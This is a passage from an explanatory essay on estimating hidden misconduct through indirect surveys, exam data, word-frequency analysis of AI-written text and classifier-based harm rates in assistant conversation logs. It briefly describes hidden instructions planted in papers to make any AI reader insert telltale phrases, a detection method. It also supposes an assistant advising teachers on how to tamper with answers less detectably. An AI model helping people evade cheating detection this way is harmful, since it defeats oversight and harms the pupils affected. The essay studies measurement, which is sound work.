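The standard error was 6.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 37%. If the same 924 people had been asked directly and had answered truthfully, the variance would have been about one twenty-fourth as large. Most of the noise comes from the harmless statements, which are true of some people and not others for reasons unrelated to cheating.

The method assumes that people count honestly and that adding the sensitive statement does not change how they respond to the others. It also fails to protect anyone for whom every statement is true, because the highest count reveals that the sensitive one is true of them. Researchers therefore include one statement that most people will count and another that most will not. Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, went further and merged the two extremes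 of a seven-statement list into a single option, "0 or 7".

### Asking cheats whether they cheated

Researchers usually judge these designs by whether they yield higher estimates of bad behaviour than a direct question, because they assume people under-report it. Walzenbach and Hinz, in *Pouring water into wine*, criticize this standard because confused answers can raise the estimate just as honest ones can. A better test compares people's answers with what they are already known to have done.

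Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, created such a group with two dice games on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Their analysis covers 6,152 Americans, each of whom played one game for a $2 bonus. In the prediction game, players guessed a roll in their heads, rolled a die on the screen and said whether they had been right. One guess in six should be right by chance, and Höglinger and Jann estimated a cheating rate of about 25% from the surplus of claimed wins. In the other game, players had to roll a six to win. They could easily infer that the software recorded the roll, and only about 5% cheated.

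Later in the survey, players answered a question about whether they had reported their result honestly. The researchers had randomly assigned them to a direct question or one of three hidden-answer designs.

| | Prediction game | Recorded game |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cheating rate | about 25% | about 5% |
| Direct question | under 5% | about 5% |
| Forced response | under 5% | slightly below zero |
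| Unrelated question | under 5% | about 5% |
| Crosswise model | about 15% | about 13% |

In the prediction game, only 10% of the cheaters admitted it when asked directly, and the forced-response and unrelated-question designs did not do significantly better. The negative estimate for forced response means some players refused to say yes when the device required it. Under the crosswise model, 28% of the cheaters confessed, but the model also classed 10.7% of the honest players as cheaters. Because honest players were the large majority, they made up about half of its 15% estimate. In the recorded game, its false-positive rate was 11.9%, and its estimate was more than twice the true rate.

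The crosswise model gave the highest rates and came closest to the truth in the prediction game, partly because two errors cancelled each other out. Nobody could have noticed this from the survey results alone.

Hoeglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a blind spot in sensitive question research*, found the same defect without needing to know what each person had done. They asked sensitive questions to which almost nobody could truthfully answer yes, so any sizeable estimate had to consist of false positives. The most widely used form of the crosswise model produced too many false positives to ignore.

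### Correcting for people who ignore the instructions

Someone who picks an answer at random reports "same" half the time, and the crosswise formula converts this into a rate of 50%. If a share $c$ of people answer at random, the expected estimate becomes

$$(1-c)\,r + \frac{c}{2}$$

A false-positive rate of 11% would mean that about 22% of people answered at random. Höglinger and Jann suspect these people were confused rather than careless, since honest players rarely made this mistake when asked directly.

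List experiments have the same weakness. Random picks average 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 and 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, so careless people again appear to have a rate of 50%. Newton's merged option happens to prevent this, because both groups choose from seven options.

A question that nearly everyone should answer with no provides a correction. If the estimate for that question is $a$, then $c$ is about $2a$, and the corrected rate for the real question is

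$$\frac{\hat r - a}{1-2a}$$

In the prediction game, players who admitted losing had nothing to confess, so their 10.7% can serve as $a$. The correction then lowers the crosswise estimate from 15% to about 6%, further from the true rate of about 25%, because it removes false confessions but doesn't account for cheats who didn't confess.

The extended crosswise model divides people into two groups and swaps the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to the harmless question in one of them. Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2020) tested this design in *Controlling social desirability bias*. Suppose the true rate is 20% and one person in ten always clicks "same". The estimate is 15.5% in the group where the probability of "yes" is 1/6, and 30.5% in the group where it is 5/6. This gap shows that some people are not following the instructions. But people who click at random shift both estimates equally,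 so comparing the groups does not detect them.

Another correction deals with people who answer no regardless of their instructions. Several of the surveys pooled in *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* used it with forced response. Suppose the device forces a yes from 25% of one group and 50% of another, and the shares answering yes are 30% and 45%. The extra forcing adds yes answers only from people who follow instructions and have nothing to confess. Raising it by 25 points added 15 points of yes answers, so these people make up 60% of each group. In the first group, a quarter of them were forced to say yes, which accounts for 15 of the 30 points. The other 15 points are people who did it and said so. The remaining 25% of the group always say no. Anywhere from none to all of them may be guilty, so the true rate could be anywhere from 15% to 40%.

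### When a direct question is good enough

Hiding the answers helps only if people would otherwise lie about them. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, analysed 30 years of list experiments to find out how often that happens. They argue that people misreport when they fear that someone whose opinion or power matters to them will judge or punish them for the truth. According to PoliSciData's summary, the bias is often less than 10 percentage points and sometimes negligible.

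When the bias is that small, the direct question may be the better choice. A list experiment as noisy as the Vietnamese one is more accurate on average only if the direct question is off by nearly 7 points. With 100 times as many people, the list experiment would be worth using for a bias of less than 1 point, as long as careless answers did not add a larger bias.

Randomized response also has a mixed record. A 2005 meta-analysis found it more accurate than direct questions on average, but the results varied widely. Höglinger and Jann report that most newer online studies have been discouraging. Their own prediction game had a bias of more than 20 points, large enough to justify an indirect method, but none of the methods they tried removed it.

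### Students and cheating with AI

Nguyen and Goto also directly asked the students who had seen the short list whether they had cheated with ChatGPT, and 9.6% admitted it, compared with an estimate of 23.7% from the list experiment. Both methods gave a figure of about 22% for students who planned to cheat with ChatGPT in the future. Perhaps students felt safe admitting a plan because the university punishes only what they have already done.

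The study's results for smaller groups are less reliable. Among newly enrolled students, the estimated rate was 30.1% for men, and the reported gap between men and women was 40.1 points. The estimate for women must therefore have been about −10%, an impossible rate. The groups were too small for the method to give a useful comparison.

Newton found nearly the same overall figures among British undergraduates in 2024. Asked directly, 8.9% said they had used AI to cheat in the past year, while the list experiment gave 21.9%, with an interval from about 9% to 35%. But another 9.4% answered the direct question by saying they had used AI but did not know whether it was cheating. In the list experiment, those students had to count the statement about cheating as either true or false. If they all counted it as true, the list experiment would have given about 18% even if nobody had hidden anything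 when asked directly.

Students' written comments show how unclear the word "cheating" was. One student whom Newton's survey marked as a cheat had asked the AI questions when stuck, "to be sure I was getting it right". Another had ChatGPT write essay plans and did not call it cheating. A list experiment can't count people who don't think they broke a rule, though it can protect those who know they did.

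A much larger survey found a lower rate. In 2024, Igor Chirikov of UC Berkeley and colleagues used an indirect method with more than 95,000 students at 20 American public universities. At least 9% of those who used AI had cheated with it, according to Kapoor, who interviewed Chirikov for the university. Chirikov considers this figure conservative, because students had to recognize that their AI use was not allowed. Newton's list experiment gave 26% for AI users, but with a standard error of 7 points.

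In the same survey, 26% of daily AI users had cheated with it, compared with 7% of monthly users. Chirikov told Kapoor that frequent users may simply be more inclined to cheat in the first place, so the gap may not mean that AI makes students less honest. Frequent users also have many more chances to cheat. A student who used AI against the rules once in every hundred sessions would probably have cheated by the end of a year of daily use, but probably not after a year of monthly use.

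### AI use that may be innocent

About 81% of the students in Newton's survey used AI, so counting all use as cheating would have made the cheating rate several times higher. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured only use. They asked 2,500 people on Prolific, a platform where researchers pay study participants, whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study. The statement did not mention whether the study allowed AI.

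They used a double list experiment, in which everyone answers two lists and sees the sensitive statement in only one of them. Each list serves as a comparison for half the sample, and averaging the two estimates reduces the noise.

| | Question | Direct | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Goto, students | Cheated with ChatGPT | 9.6% | 23.7% (10–37%) |
| Newton, students | Cheated with AI in the past year | 8.9% | 21.9% (9–35%) |
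| Sehgal and colleagues, online workers | Ever used AI on a study | 11.3% | 14.2% (10–19%) |

The workers' two rates did not differ significantly, but chat records suggest that many workers did have AI use to hide. Sehgal and colleagues also examined ChatGPT histories donated by 408 weekly users and found that 68.4% had used ChatGPT on at least one study. About 63% of the people in the survey were weekly users. If they used ChatGPT for studies at the same rate as the donors, at least 43% of the whole sample had used AI on a study, three times the list estimate.

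The donors may not be typical, though. They had each completed about 1,750 studies, and someone who consulted ChatGPT on one of them could easily have forgotten it. Only 1% of their submissions involved AI assistance, and 13.5% of the donors had used it on 2% or more of theirs. The survey questions may therefore have detected mainly the regular users. The researchers could confirm a ban on AI and see a payment decision for only 60 of the assisted submissions. The workers were paid for all 60.

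People also have reasons to hide AI use that breaks no rule. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), participants could spend some of their own money to reduce the bonus of someone who had done a counting task. They destroyed 36% of the earnings of people who had relied entirely on AI, although the task allowed AI use. In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 112 of 180 users said they had concealed their AI use from somebody. Counting all of them as dishonest would misclassify people who hid it out of embarrassment rather than to cheat.

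The evidence on researchers is more limited. *Academics and Generative AI* (2025) asked 214 university teachers who use AI what it calls indirect questions, but it used no chance device or comparison list, so each answer still shows what that person chose to say. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reports that authors declared using AI writing tools in only 76 of more than 75,000 recent papers, but this count doesn't show how many authors broke their journal's rules.

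### A limit on what one answer reveals

Computer scientists later gave Warner's idea a precise measure of privacy. A procedure is differentially private if changing one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means more privacy. In Warner's design with $p$ = 0.75, a guilty person says yes 75% of the time and an innocent one 25% of the time, so

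$$e^{\varepsilon} = \frac{0.75}{0.25} = 3 \qquad\qquad \varepsilon = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$$

An employer who thought there was a 20% chance that a particular worker had faked a claim would raise that estimate to 43% after a yes and lower it to 8% after a no, so neither answer would justify an accusation. The crosswise model with January and February birthdays has a factor of 5, or an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.6, as long as the researcher can't look up the mother's birthday. List experiments offer no such guarantee, because a count can reveal a person's answer with certainty.

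The protection weakens each time a worker answers the same question with a fresh spin. Over ten answers, the factor can grow from 3 to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which would make the true answer obvious.

Software makers have used this kind of randomization to collect statistics from devices. In 2014, Google engineers described RAPPOR, a system that let the Chrome browser report settings such as the user's home page, which malware sometimes changes. The browser added random noise before sending each report, so Google could estimate how common a setting was without learning any one user's true value. RAPPOR stored a randomized answer on the device and based later reports on it, so that the noise could not be averaged out over repeated reports. Apple has used related methods to learn which emoji are popular, and Microsoft to estimate how long people use apps in Windows.

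This protects people even from the company that collects the data, but it makes the estimate much less precise. With a million users and an $\varepsilon$ of 1.1, the randomization alone throws off the estimated number of guilty users by about 870. A company that already held the true answers could instead add noise once, to the published total, and be off by only one or two. That is more practical for chat logs, which the developer usually has anyway, than for confessions, which users may not want the developer to have.

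### What a developer could ask its users

An assistant's developer could put Warner's question inside the product. The app would ask, "In the past month, did you submit anything you knew to be false that the assistant helped you write?" The user would tap an answer, and the device would reverse it one time in four before sending it. Users wouldn't have to understand a spinner or follow an instruction to say yes, which would remove much of the confusion that spoiled the online surveys. They would still have to believe that the app reversed some answers, and they would still have to answer truthfully, because the device can't check whether a dinner took place the way it can check a browser's home page.

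The developer could then compare users randomly assigned to two versions of the assistant. Suppose 5% of users of the old version submit something false and 5.5% of users of the new one do. If everyone answered truthfully, the developer would need about 500,000 answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with about 31,000 if it asked the question directly. The developer of a popular product could collect that many. But if only one guilty user in ten confessed, as in the prediction game, the reported rates would be 0.5% and 0.55%, and the developer would need about 47 million per group.

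## Signs of misconduct in exam results, documents and other records

Even a survey that protects every answer fails if guilty people won't confess. Exam papers, expense claims and published articles don't depend on confessions, because people produce them for other reasons and dishonesty can leave traces in them. As with coin flips, the analyst measures the excess over what honest people would have produced, but here the analyst must first estimate the honest pattern, usually from earlier years or from people who probably didn't cheat. Most mistakes occur in this estimate.

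### Teachers who changed their pupils' answers

Chicago's public schools give children a multiple-choice test each spring. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) suspected that some teachers were correcting pupils' answer sheets before handing them in. They had every pupil's answer to every question from 1993 to 2000, but not the sheets themselves, so they could not look for erasures.

They looked for two signs instead. The first was a jump in a class's scores that disappeared a year later, because the pupils had not really learned the material. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain against all the others on a scale from 0 to 1, and did the same for the gain those pupils made the following year. They then calculated

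$$\text{score} = (\text{rank this year})^2 + (1-\text{rank next year})^2$$

A class at the 95th percentile one year and the 10th the next scores 1.71 out of a possible 2. If a good teacher produced the same first-year jump and the pupils made average progress the next year, the class would score only 1.15.

The second sign was a strange pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt combined four measures of this, including long blocks of identical answers and pupils who got hard questions right but missed easy ones.

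Either sign can have an innocent cause, but in honest classes the two are almost unrelated, so they rarely occur together. Suppose we take the top 5% of 1,000 classes on each sign, which gives two groups of 50. If the signs were unrelated, we would expect two or three classes to be in both groups. If 13 are in both, cheating probably accounts for about ten of them.

Jacob and Levitt allowed for a slight relationship between the signs, which they measured among classes whose answers were only a little stranger than average, where they expected few cheats. They then extended that relationship to the classes with the strangest answers and counted the excess over what it predicted. Depending on the cutoffs, they estimated that teachers had cheated in 1.1% to 2.1% of classes on any one test, and in 3.4% to 5.6% on at least one of the year's four tests.

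The extended line is the method's weak point, because if honest classes with very strange answers also had erratic scores, there would be an excess without any cheating. To check for this, Jacob and Levitt shuffled real pupils into imaginary classes, where no teacher could have changed a whole class's answers. The method detected no cheating in these classes.

They also altered real answers to test the method. It flagged a class a little under 60% of the time when they corrected the same six consecutive questions for half the students, and 34% of the time when they scattered the corrections. It wrongly flagged good teaching that produced similar gains in 2% of cases. Because the method missed many of the altered classes and raised few false alarms, its estimates of cheating are probably too low.

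The best check came in 2002, when the school district let Jacob and Levitt choose classes for a second test a few weeks after the first. Specially trained staff retested 117 classes and guarded the answer sheets (Jacob and Levitt, 2002, *Catching Cheating Teachers*). The table shows the reading results, except for the last row, which combines reading and maths. A pupil typically gains about 15 points a year on the reading scale.

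| Class | Gain on the original test | Change on the retest | Gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain, strange answers | 28.8 | −16.2 | 12.6 |
| Ordinary gain, strange answers | 16.6 | −8.8 | 7.8 |
| Large gain, ordinary answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random | 14.5 | −2.3 | 12.2 |

Pupils knew that the retest didn't count, so some may not have tried as hard. The randomly chosen classes suggest that this explains only about two of the 16 points that the most suspicious classes lost. Regression to the mean doesn't explain the rest, because classes with large gains but ordinary answers kept those gains. The maths results were similar but less clear-cut. The retest checked a slightly different version of the method, because the researchers had to pick the classes before the following year's scores existed.

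The method could also measure a change in cheating. From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if too few pupils read at the national standard, and it later made weak pupils repeat a year. In low-scoring classes, the estimated cheating rate rose by about 0.4 percentage points in response to the first policy and 0.65 in response to the second, from an average of 1.1%. High-scoring classes, which were at little risk of penalties under either policy, showed no significant change.

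A comparison over time works only if the method catches the same proportion of cheats in both periods, and an AI assistant could change that proportion by helping people cheat more skilfully. Suppose that 5% of teachers cheat crudely and the method catches 60% of them, so the measured rate is 3%. An assistant then advises teachers to spread out the answers they correct. If 8% now cheat but the method catches only 34% of them, the measured rate falls to 2.7% even though cheating has risen by more than half.

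### Scores just above the pass mark

Cheating can also leave a bump in the data next to a threshold. Students in New York had to pass the state's Regents exams to graduate, with important cutoffs at 55 and 65 out of 100, and for years teachers marked the exams of students at their own school. Scores normally form a smooth curve. If 1,000 students would be expected to fail narrowly based on that curve, but only 600 did and 400 more than expected scored just above the pass mark, then teachers probably raised about 40% of the narrowly failing scores to a pass.

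Dee, Dobbie and colleagues estimate in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* that between 2004 and 2010 teachers inflated more than 40% of the scores that would have been just below a cutoff, or about 6% of all the exams.

This kind of bunching can have innocent causes. Students who fail may retake an exam until they pass, so Dee and colleagues counted only first attempts. The conversion from raw points to the 100-point scale also creates spikes, and they used the official charts to correct for these. Students could not aim for exactly 65, because only the markers saw those charts. The strongest evidence against an innocent cause is that the bunching shrank by about 80% in 2011, when the state told schools to stop re-marking near misses, and vanished in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the marking.

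Expense claims are harder to interpret because people can choose how much they spend. If an employer asks for receipts only above $75, a cluster of claims for $74 dinners may come from employees who invented the amount or from employees who spent less to avoid the paperwork. An assistant that reminded every user of the limit could enlarge the cluster without making anyone less honest.

### Estimating AI use from word counts

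The usual baseline for AI-written text is what people wrote before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Some words became far more common soon afterwards. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) examined peer reviews, the reports in which researchers judge each other's papers before publication. It found that the chance of a sentence containing "meticulous" rose about 35-fold in the reviews for ICLR 2024, a large AI conference.

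Liang and colleagues treated the reviews as a mixture of human and AI text:

$$(1-\alpha)P + \alpha Q$$

Here $P$ describes how often each word occurs in human writing, $Q$ how often it occurs in AI writing, and $\alpha$ is the share of AI text. With a single word, the calculation is the same as for randomized response. If the word appears in a share $p$ of human texts, a share $p_{\text{AI}}$ of AI texts and a share $q$ of the collection, then

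$$\alpha = \frac{q-p}{p_{\text{AI}}-p}$$

Suppose a word appears in 2% of human reviews, 22% of AI reviews and 4% of this year's reviews. The share of this year's reviews written by AI is then (4 − 2)/(22 − 2), or 10%.

Liang and colleagues used thousands of adjectives at once. They took $P$ from older reviews and $Q$ from reviews they had an AI model write about the same kinds of paper. From these they calculated how probable the adjectives in each sentence $x_i$ would be if a person or an AI had written it, and then chose the $\alpha$ that maximizes

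$$\sum_i \log\big[(1-\alpha)P(x_i)+\alpha Q(x_i)\big]$$

The calculation estimates the overall share of AI text without labeling individual sentences as human or AI. When the researchers mixed human and AI reviews in known proportions, the estimates for the conferences were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share.

The estimated AI share of sentences in reviews rose from 1.6% to 10.6% at ICLR and from 1.9% to 9.1% at NeurIPS, another AI conference. It was 6.5% and 16.9% at two others, but did not rise significantly in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals. Correcting grammar with ChatGPT barely affected the estimate, but when ChatGPT expanded an outline into a full review, almost all of the result counted as AI text. The method would therefore give similar estimates for reviewers who formed every judgement themselves and had ChatGPT turn their notes into prose, and for reviewers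 who had ChatGPT write the review without reading the paper.

The result also depends on how well $Q$ matches the AI text that people submit. In the single-word example, if only 12% of real users' AI reviews contained the word, the true share would be 20% rather than 10%. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) point out in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* that two studies using this approach on the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024 estimated AI shares of 35% and 18%.

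*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) estimates AI use without sample AI text. It extends each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024 and measures how far the real frequency exceeded it, much as epidemiologists count excess deaths. "Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more biomedical abstracts than expected, so AI had probably been used on at least 5.2% of them. Combining many words raised the minimum to 13.5%. By country, it ranged from about 5% for authors in Britain to about 20% in China, but native speakers may be better at deleting words that reveal AI use.

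Holzwarth and colleagues turned this minimum into an estimate. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%. AI could only have added the word to the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, so the 17-point excess implies that AI affected at least 17/67, or 25%, of abstracts. They then repeated the calculation with large sets of words, chosen so that almost every AI-edited text would contain at least one, and estimated that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of AI by the end of 2025.

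These estimates are much higher than most other recent ones, partly because a full paper counts if AI helped with any part of it. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) gives estimates of 26.9% or 18.8% for engineering abstracts from 2025, depending on the method. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) reports that a separate analysis classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-written.

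### When AI use breaks a rule

None of these figures is a rate of misconduct, because many journals and conferences allow some AI use. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) notes that ICLR let reviewers write with AI in 2026, while NeurIPS banned it for the main reviewing tasks in 2025.

A third conference, ICML, had both kinds of rule at once. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, report that some of its reviewers could not use AI at all, while others could use it to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge papers or draft reviews. Three methods gave very different pictures of how many people broke the full ban:

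| Method | AI use under the ban |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in the papers | about 1.5% of reviews |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers |
| Text classifier | about half of reviews |

The hidden instructions told any AI that read a paper to include two odd phrases in its output. They almost never wrongly flagged a reviewer, but they missed anyone who rewrote the AI's text or never uploaded the file. The survey left out reviewers the instructions had flagged, and fewer than one in ten of those invited responded. The classifier can mistake human writing for AI. The true rate is probably well above 1.5%, but we can't tell from these results whether it is closer to a fifth or a half.

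The effect of the rule is easier to estimate because the conference randomly assigned 1,920 of the reviewers to one of the two policies. The classifier labeled 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the looser policy, a difference of about 13 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 7 to 19. Classifier errors that occur at the same rate in both groups could shrink this difference but not create it.

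Of the reviewers under the looser policy, 91.5% said they had used AI and 36.5% admitted a use that the policy prohibited. ICML had banned AI for all reviewers the year before, and under that rule everyone in the 91.5% would have been in violation.

A reference to a paper that does not exist is closer to misconduct, whatever the rules on AI. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that four collections of research papers gained about 147,000 such references in 2025. Most of the affected papers had only a few, which looks more like careless checking than wholesale fabrication. AI models also invented references at rates ranging from 20% to 91% in tests between 2023 and 2025, so a better model could reduce the number of false references even if authors checked no more carefully.

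### Homework against supervised exams

The Chicago retest suggests a way to look for cheating with AI without examining the text at all. If students have chatbots do their homework, their homework marks should rise while their marks in supervised exams stay the same or fall. The numbers here are invented:

| | Homework average | Exam average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chatbots | 78 | 70 | 8 |
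| After chatbots | 88 | 68 | 20 |

The gap has grown by 12 points, but that figure alone doesn't show what share of students cheated, because the share depends on how much a chatbot raises a homework mark. If a chatbot adds 30 points, 40% of students would have to use one to produce the change, and if it adds 15, 80% would.

Homework marks may also rise while exam marks fall without any misconduct. A chatbot that explains mistakes before the deadline raises homework marks just as a good tutor does, and many courses allow this. Students who rely on permitted help may then learn less and do worse in the exam. Teachers may also set harder exams or move essays into the classroom once homework no longer separates strong students from weak ones, so marks from before and after the change come from different tasks.

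Comparing online tests taken at home with tests taken in person raises the same difficulties, and nerves or a poor internet connection may add to the gap in marks. The Chicago design avoided many of these problems because the same pupils took another version of the same test within weeks. A university could likewise ask a random sample of students to repeat part of their homework under supervision a few days later. Some marks would fall even if everyone had worked alone, so the university would need to compare the fall with the usual one from before chatbots, or with the fall in a group without access to them.

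### When the honest baseline moves

Another problem with word counts is that people pick up words from AI. Kobak and colleagues cannot tell a paper that ChatGPT edited from one whose author has started to write like ChatGPT, though they expect this to have a much smaller and slower effect than AI editing. Ordinary changes in language are less of a concern, since no word's frequency in their data exceeded its expected level by more than one percentage point from 2013 to 2019. But that was before hundreds of millions of people began reading AI text every week.

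Suppose a company forbids employees to use AI to write the explanations in their expense claims, and checks 100,000 explanations a year for a set of telltale words. The words appear in 20% of the explanations people wrote before chatbots and in 60% of those AI writes. AI writes 10% of the explanations every year, but employees who write their own gradually adopt the words.

| Year | Human texts with the words | All texts with the words | Estimated AI share | True AI share |
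|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24.0% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 24% | 27.6% | 19% | 10% |
| 3 | 28% | 31.2% | 28% | 10% |

The company would conclude that rule-breaking had nearly tripled, when nothing had changed except its honest employees' vocabulary. If the human rate rises by $d$ above the old baseline, the estimate is too high by

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,d}{p_{\text{AI}}-p}$$

which in the third year is 0.9 × 0.08/0.40, or 18 percentage points. With 100,000 explanations, the 95% interval for that year would run from about 27% to 29%, nowhere near the truth.

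The same concern applies to the 89% figure for biomedical papers, but drift would have to be large to overturn it. Suppose 20% of papers once contained none of the telltale words and now only 2% do. The share of papers without those words has fallen by 90%, so the estimated AI share is 90%. If changes in people's own word choice had already cut the word-free share to 10%, the estimate would still be 80%, and if they had cut it to 5%, the estimate would be 60%.

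Classifiers can also become less accurate as people's writing changes. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) reports that the share of Japanese grant abstracts classed as AI-written rose from 5.6% to 19.2% in one year. The classifier flagged almost no abstracts from 2022, which is good evidence that it rarely mistook human writing for AI writing then, but weaker evidence that it rarely does so now.

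The estimated share can also be too low. Some authors now avoid words that readers associate with AI, and newer models may use them less. If AI used the company's telltale words in only 40% of its explanations, and employees still used them in 20%, the estimated share would fall to 5% even if employees' behaviour had not changed. A developer comparing two versions of an assistant could mistake a change in its prose style for a change in its users' honesty.

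The company could correct its baseline by asking a random sample of employees to write explanations under supervision each year. In the third year, the words would appear in 28% of those texts, and the formula would give the correct answer, (31.2 − 28)/(60 − 28) = 10%. The company would also need fresh samples of AI writing whenever employees switched to a new model.

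## Estimating harm rates from conversation logs

An expense claim shows only the result of someone's work with an assistant. The assistant's developer usually has the conversation that led to it, including the user's requests, the assistant's replies and sometimes the user's plans. Developers have begun to publish estimates of how often conversations go wrong, based on these logs. People could not read millions of conversations, and few users would want them to, so an AI model reads them and the developer publishes only totals and general descriptions.

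### From conversations to a published rate

The best-documented system for estimating harm rates from conversation logs is Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe in *Clio* (2024). Suppose Anthropic wanted to know how often users ask for help with a false expense claim. It would start by drawing a random sample of conversations, and the sampling method can change the estimate. In some studies, Clio samples the assistant's replies and then keeps one per conversation, which favours long conversations. If 1% of conversations concern false claims, and each of those has 20 replies while the others have five, this method would estimate the rate at nearly 4%.

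Next, a model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out names and other private details. The system counts the answers to multiple-choice questions and groups open-ended answers with similar meanings. A model then writes a title and short description for each group. The system discards groups with too few conversations or users, and another model removes any description that still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, automated checks found private information in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

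The minimum group size protects users, but it can hide rare acts. Suppose the minimum is 50, and 120 people in the sample ask for fake receipts. If the model sorts them into groups of 40 for meals, taxis and hotels, none of the groups is reported. Asking a yes-or-no question about fake receipts for each conversation would have counted all 120. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove a behaviour is absent.

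Reviewers also read 200 conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged by safety tools, and judged 96% of Clio's summaries accurate. In a test on about 19,500 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right topic. Its accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about harmful topics, such as cheating in school. This accuracy is enough to show that coding is a more popular topic than cookery, but when an act occurs in one conversation in a thousand, even a 1% error rate can produce about ten false positives for every real case.

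### When most flags are wrong

Suppose that 0.1% of conversations really do contain a request for help with a false claim. The classifier, the model that labels conversations, has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags four in five of these. Its false-positive rate is 0.5%, so it also flags one innocent conversation in 200. Among a million conversations, it would flag:

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
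| Real requests | 1,000 | 800 |
| Innocent conversations | 999,000 | 4,995 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,795 |

About 86% of the flags are wrong, and the flagged share is nearly six times the true rate. If the developer knows both error rates, it can correct for this:

$$\text{true prevalence} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

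Here the formula gives (0.5795 − 0.5)/(80 − 0.5), or 0.1%. The same formula recovers a group's rate from randomized survey answers, where the noise comes from a spinner instead of a classifier's mistakes. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI models that grade other models' work, with error rates estimated from human-labelled examples.

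Suppose the developer releases a new assistant that often adds a warning about fraud when it helps with expenses. Users' behaviour does not change, but the word "fraud" now appears in more innocent conversations, which raises the classifier's false-positive rate to 0.55%. The number of flags rises by only 9%, to about 6,295. But if the developer still corrects the count with the old false-positive rate, the estimated prevalence becomes (0.6295 − 0.5)/79.5, or 0.163%, an apparent rise of 63%.

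The correction subtracts most of the flags but none of the error, so an error that is small relative to all the flags becomes large relative to those that remain. Even with a million conversations, the 95% interval would run from about 0.14% to 0.18% and exclude the true rate.

The developer could instead assume that the shares of flagged and unflagged conversations that are real cases have not changed. The apparent rise would then be only 7%. But if real requests doubled and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, this method would show a rise of 11%. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) compares the two kinds of assumption and finds that violations of either matter less when the classifier is better. If the false-positive rate had started at 0.05% and risen by a tenth as before, the first method would have shown a rise of 6% rather than 63%.

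### Checking the classifier by hand

The safeguard is to have people label a random sample of conversations from each version of the assistant, so that the error rates come from the same kind of text as the flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the correction above with prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, this method takes the flagged share of all conversations and subtracts the classifier's average error in the hand-labelled sample. If the classifier flags 0.63% of conversations, and its flags in the sample exceed the real cases by 0.53 percentage points, the estimate is 0.10%. The new writing style doesn't bias the estimate because it also appears in the sample.

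The difficulty is that people would have to read so many conversations. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.50% to 0.55%, they would need to label about 330,000 innocent conversations from each version.

Concentrating on flagged conversations requires much less reading. If reviewers read a random 2,000 flagged conversations from each version, they would find about 276 real requests with the old assistant and 254 with the new one. Multiplying the share of flagged conversations that are real requests by the share of all conversations that are flagged gives 0.080% for both versions. The 95% interval for the difference is about 0.013 percentage points either way, which is narrow enough to rule out the false rise.

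But reading only the flagged conversations doesn't show reviewers how many real requests the classifier missed. In the example, only about one in 5,000 unflagged conversations is a real request, so reading 10,000 of them would turn up about two. Reviewers can find more by reading a larger share of the conversations that the classifier rated as suspicious but did not flag, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

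Classifiers can miss a much larger share of some kinds of conversation than of others. When Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers, the classifiers had flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing extreme sexual and violent fiction, but only 31% in one about unrestricted role-play. The classifiers also tended to miss translations of sexual content and to wrongly flag advice on résumés and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters. A change in what users talk about can therefore change the rates of both missed and wrongly flagged conversations, even if the assistant writes exactly as before.

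### Conversations that could distort a user's judgement

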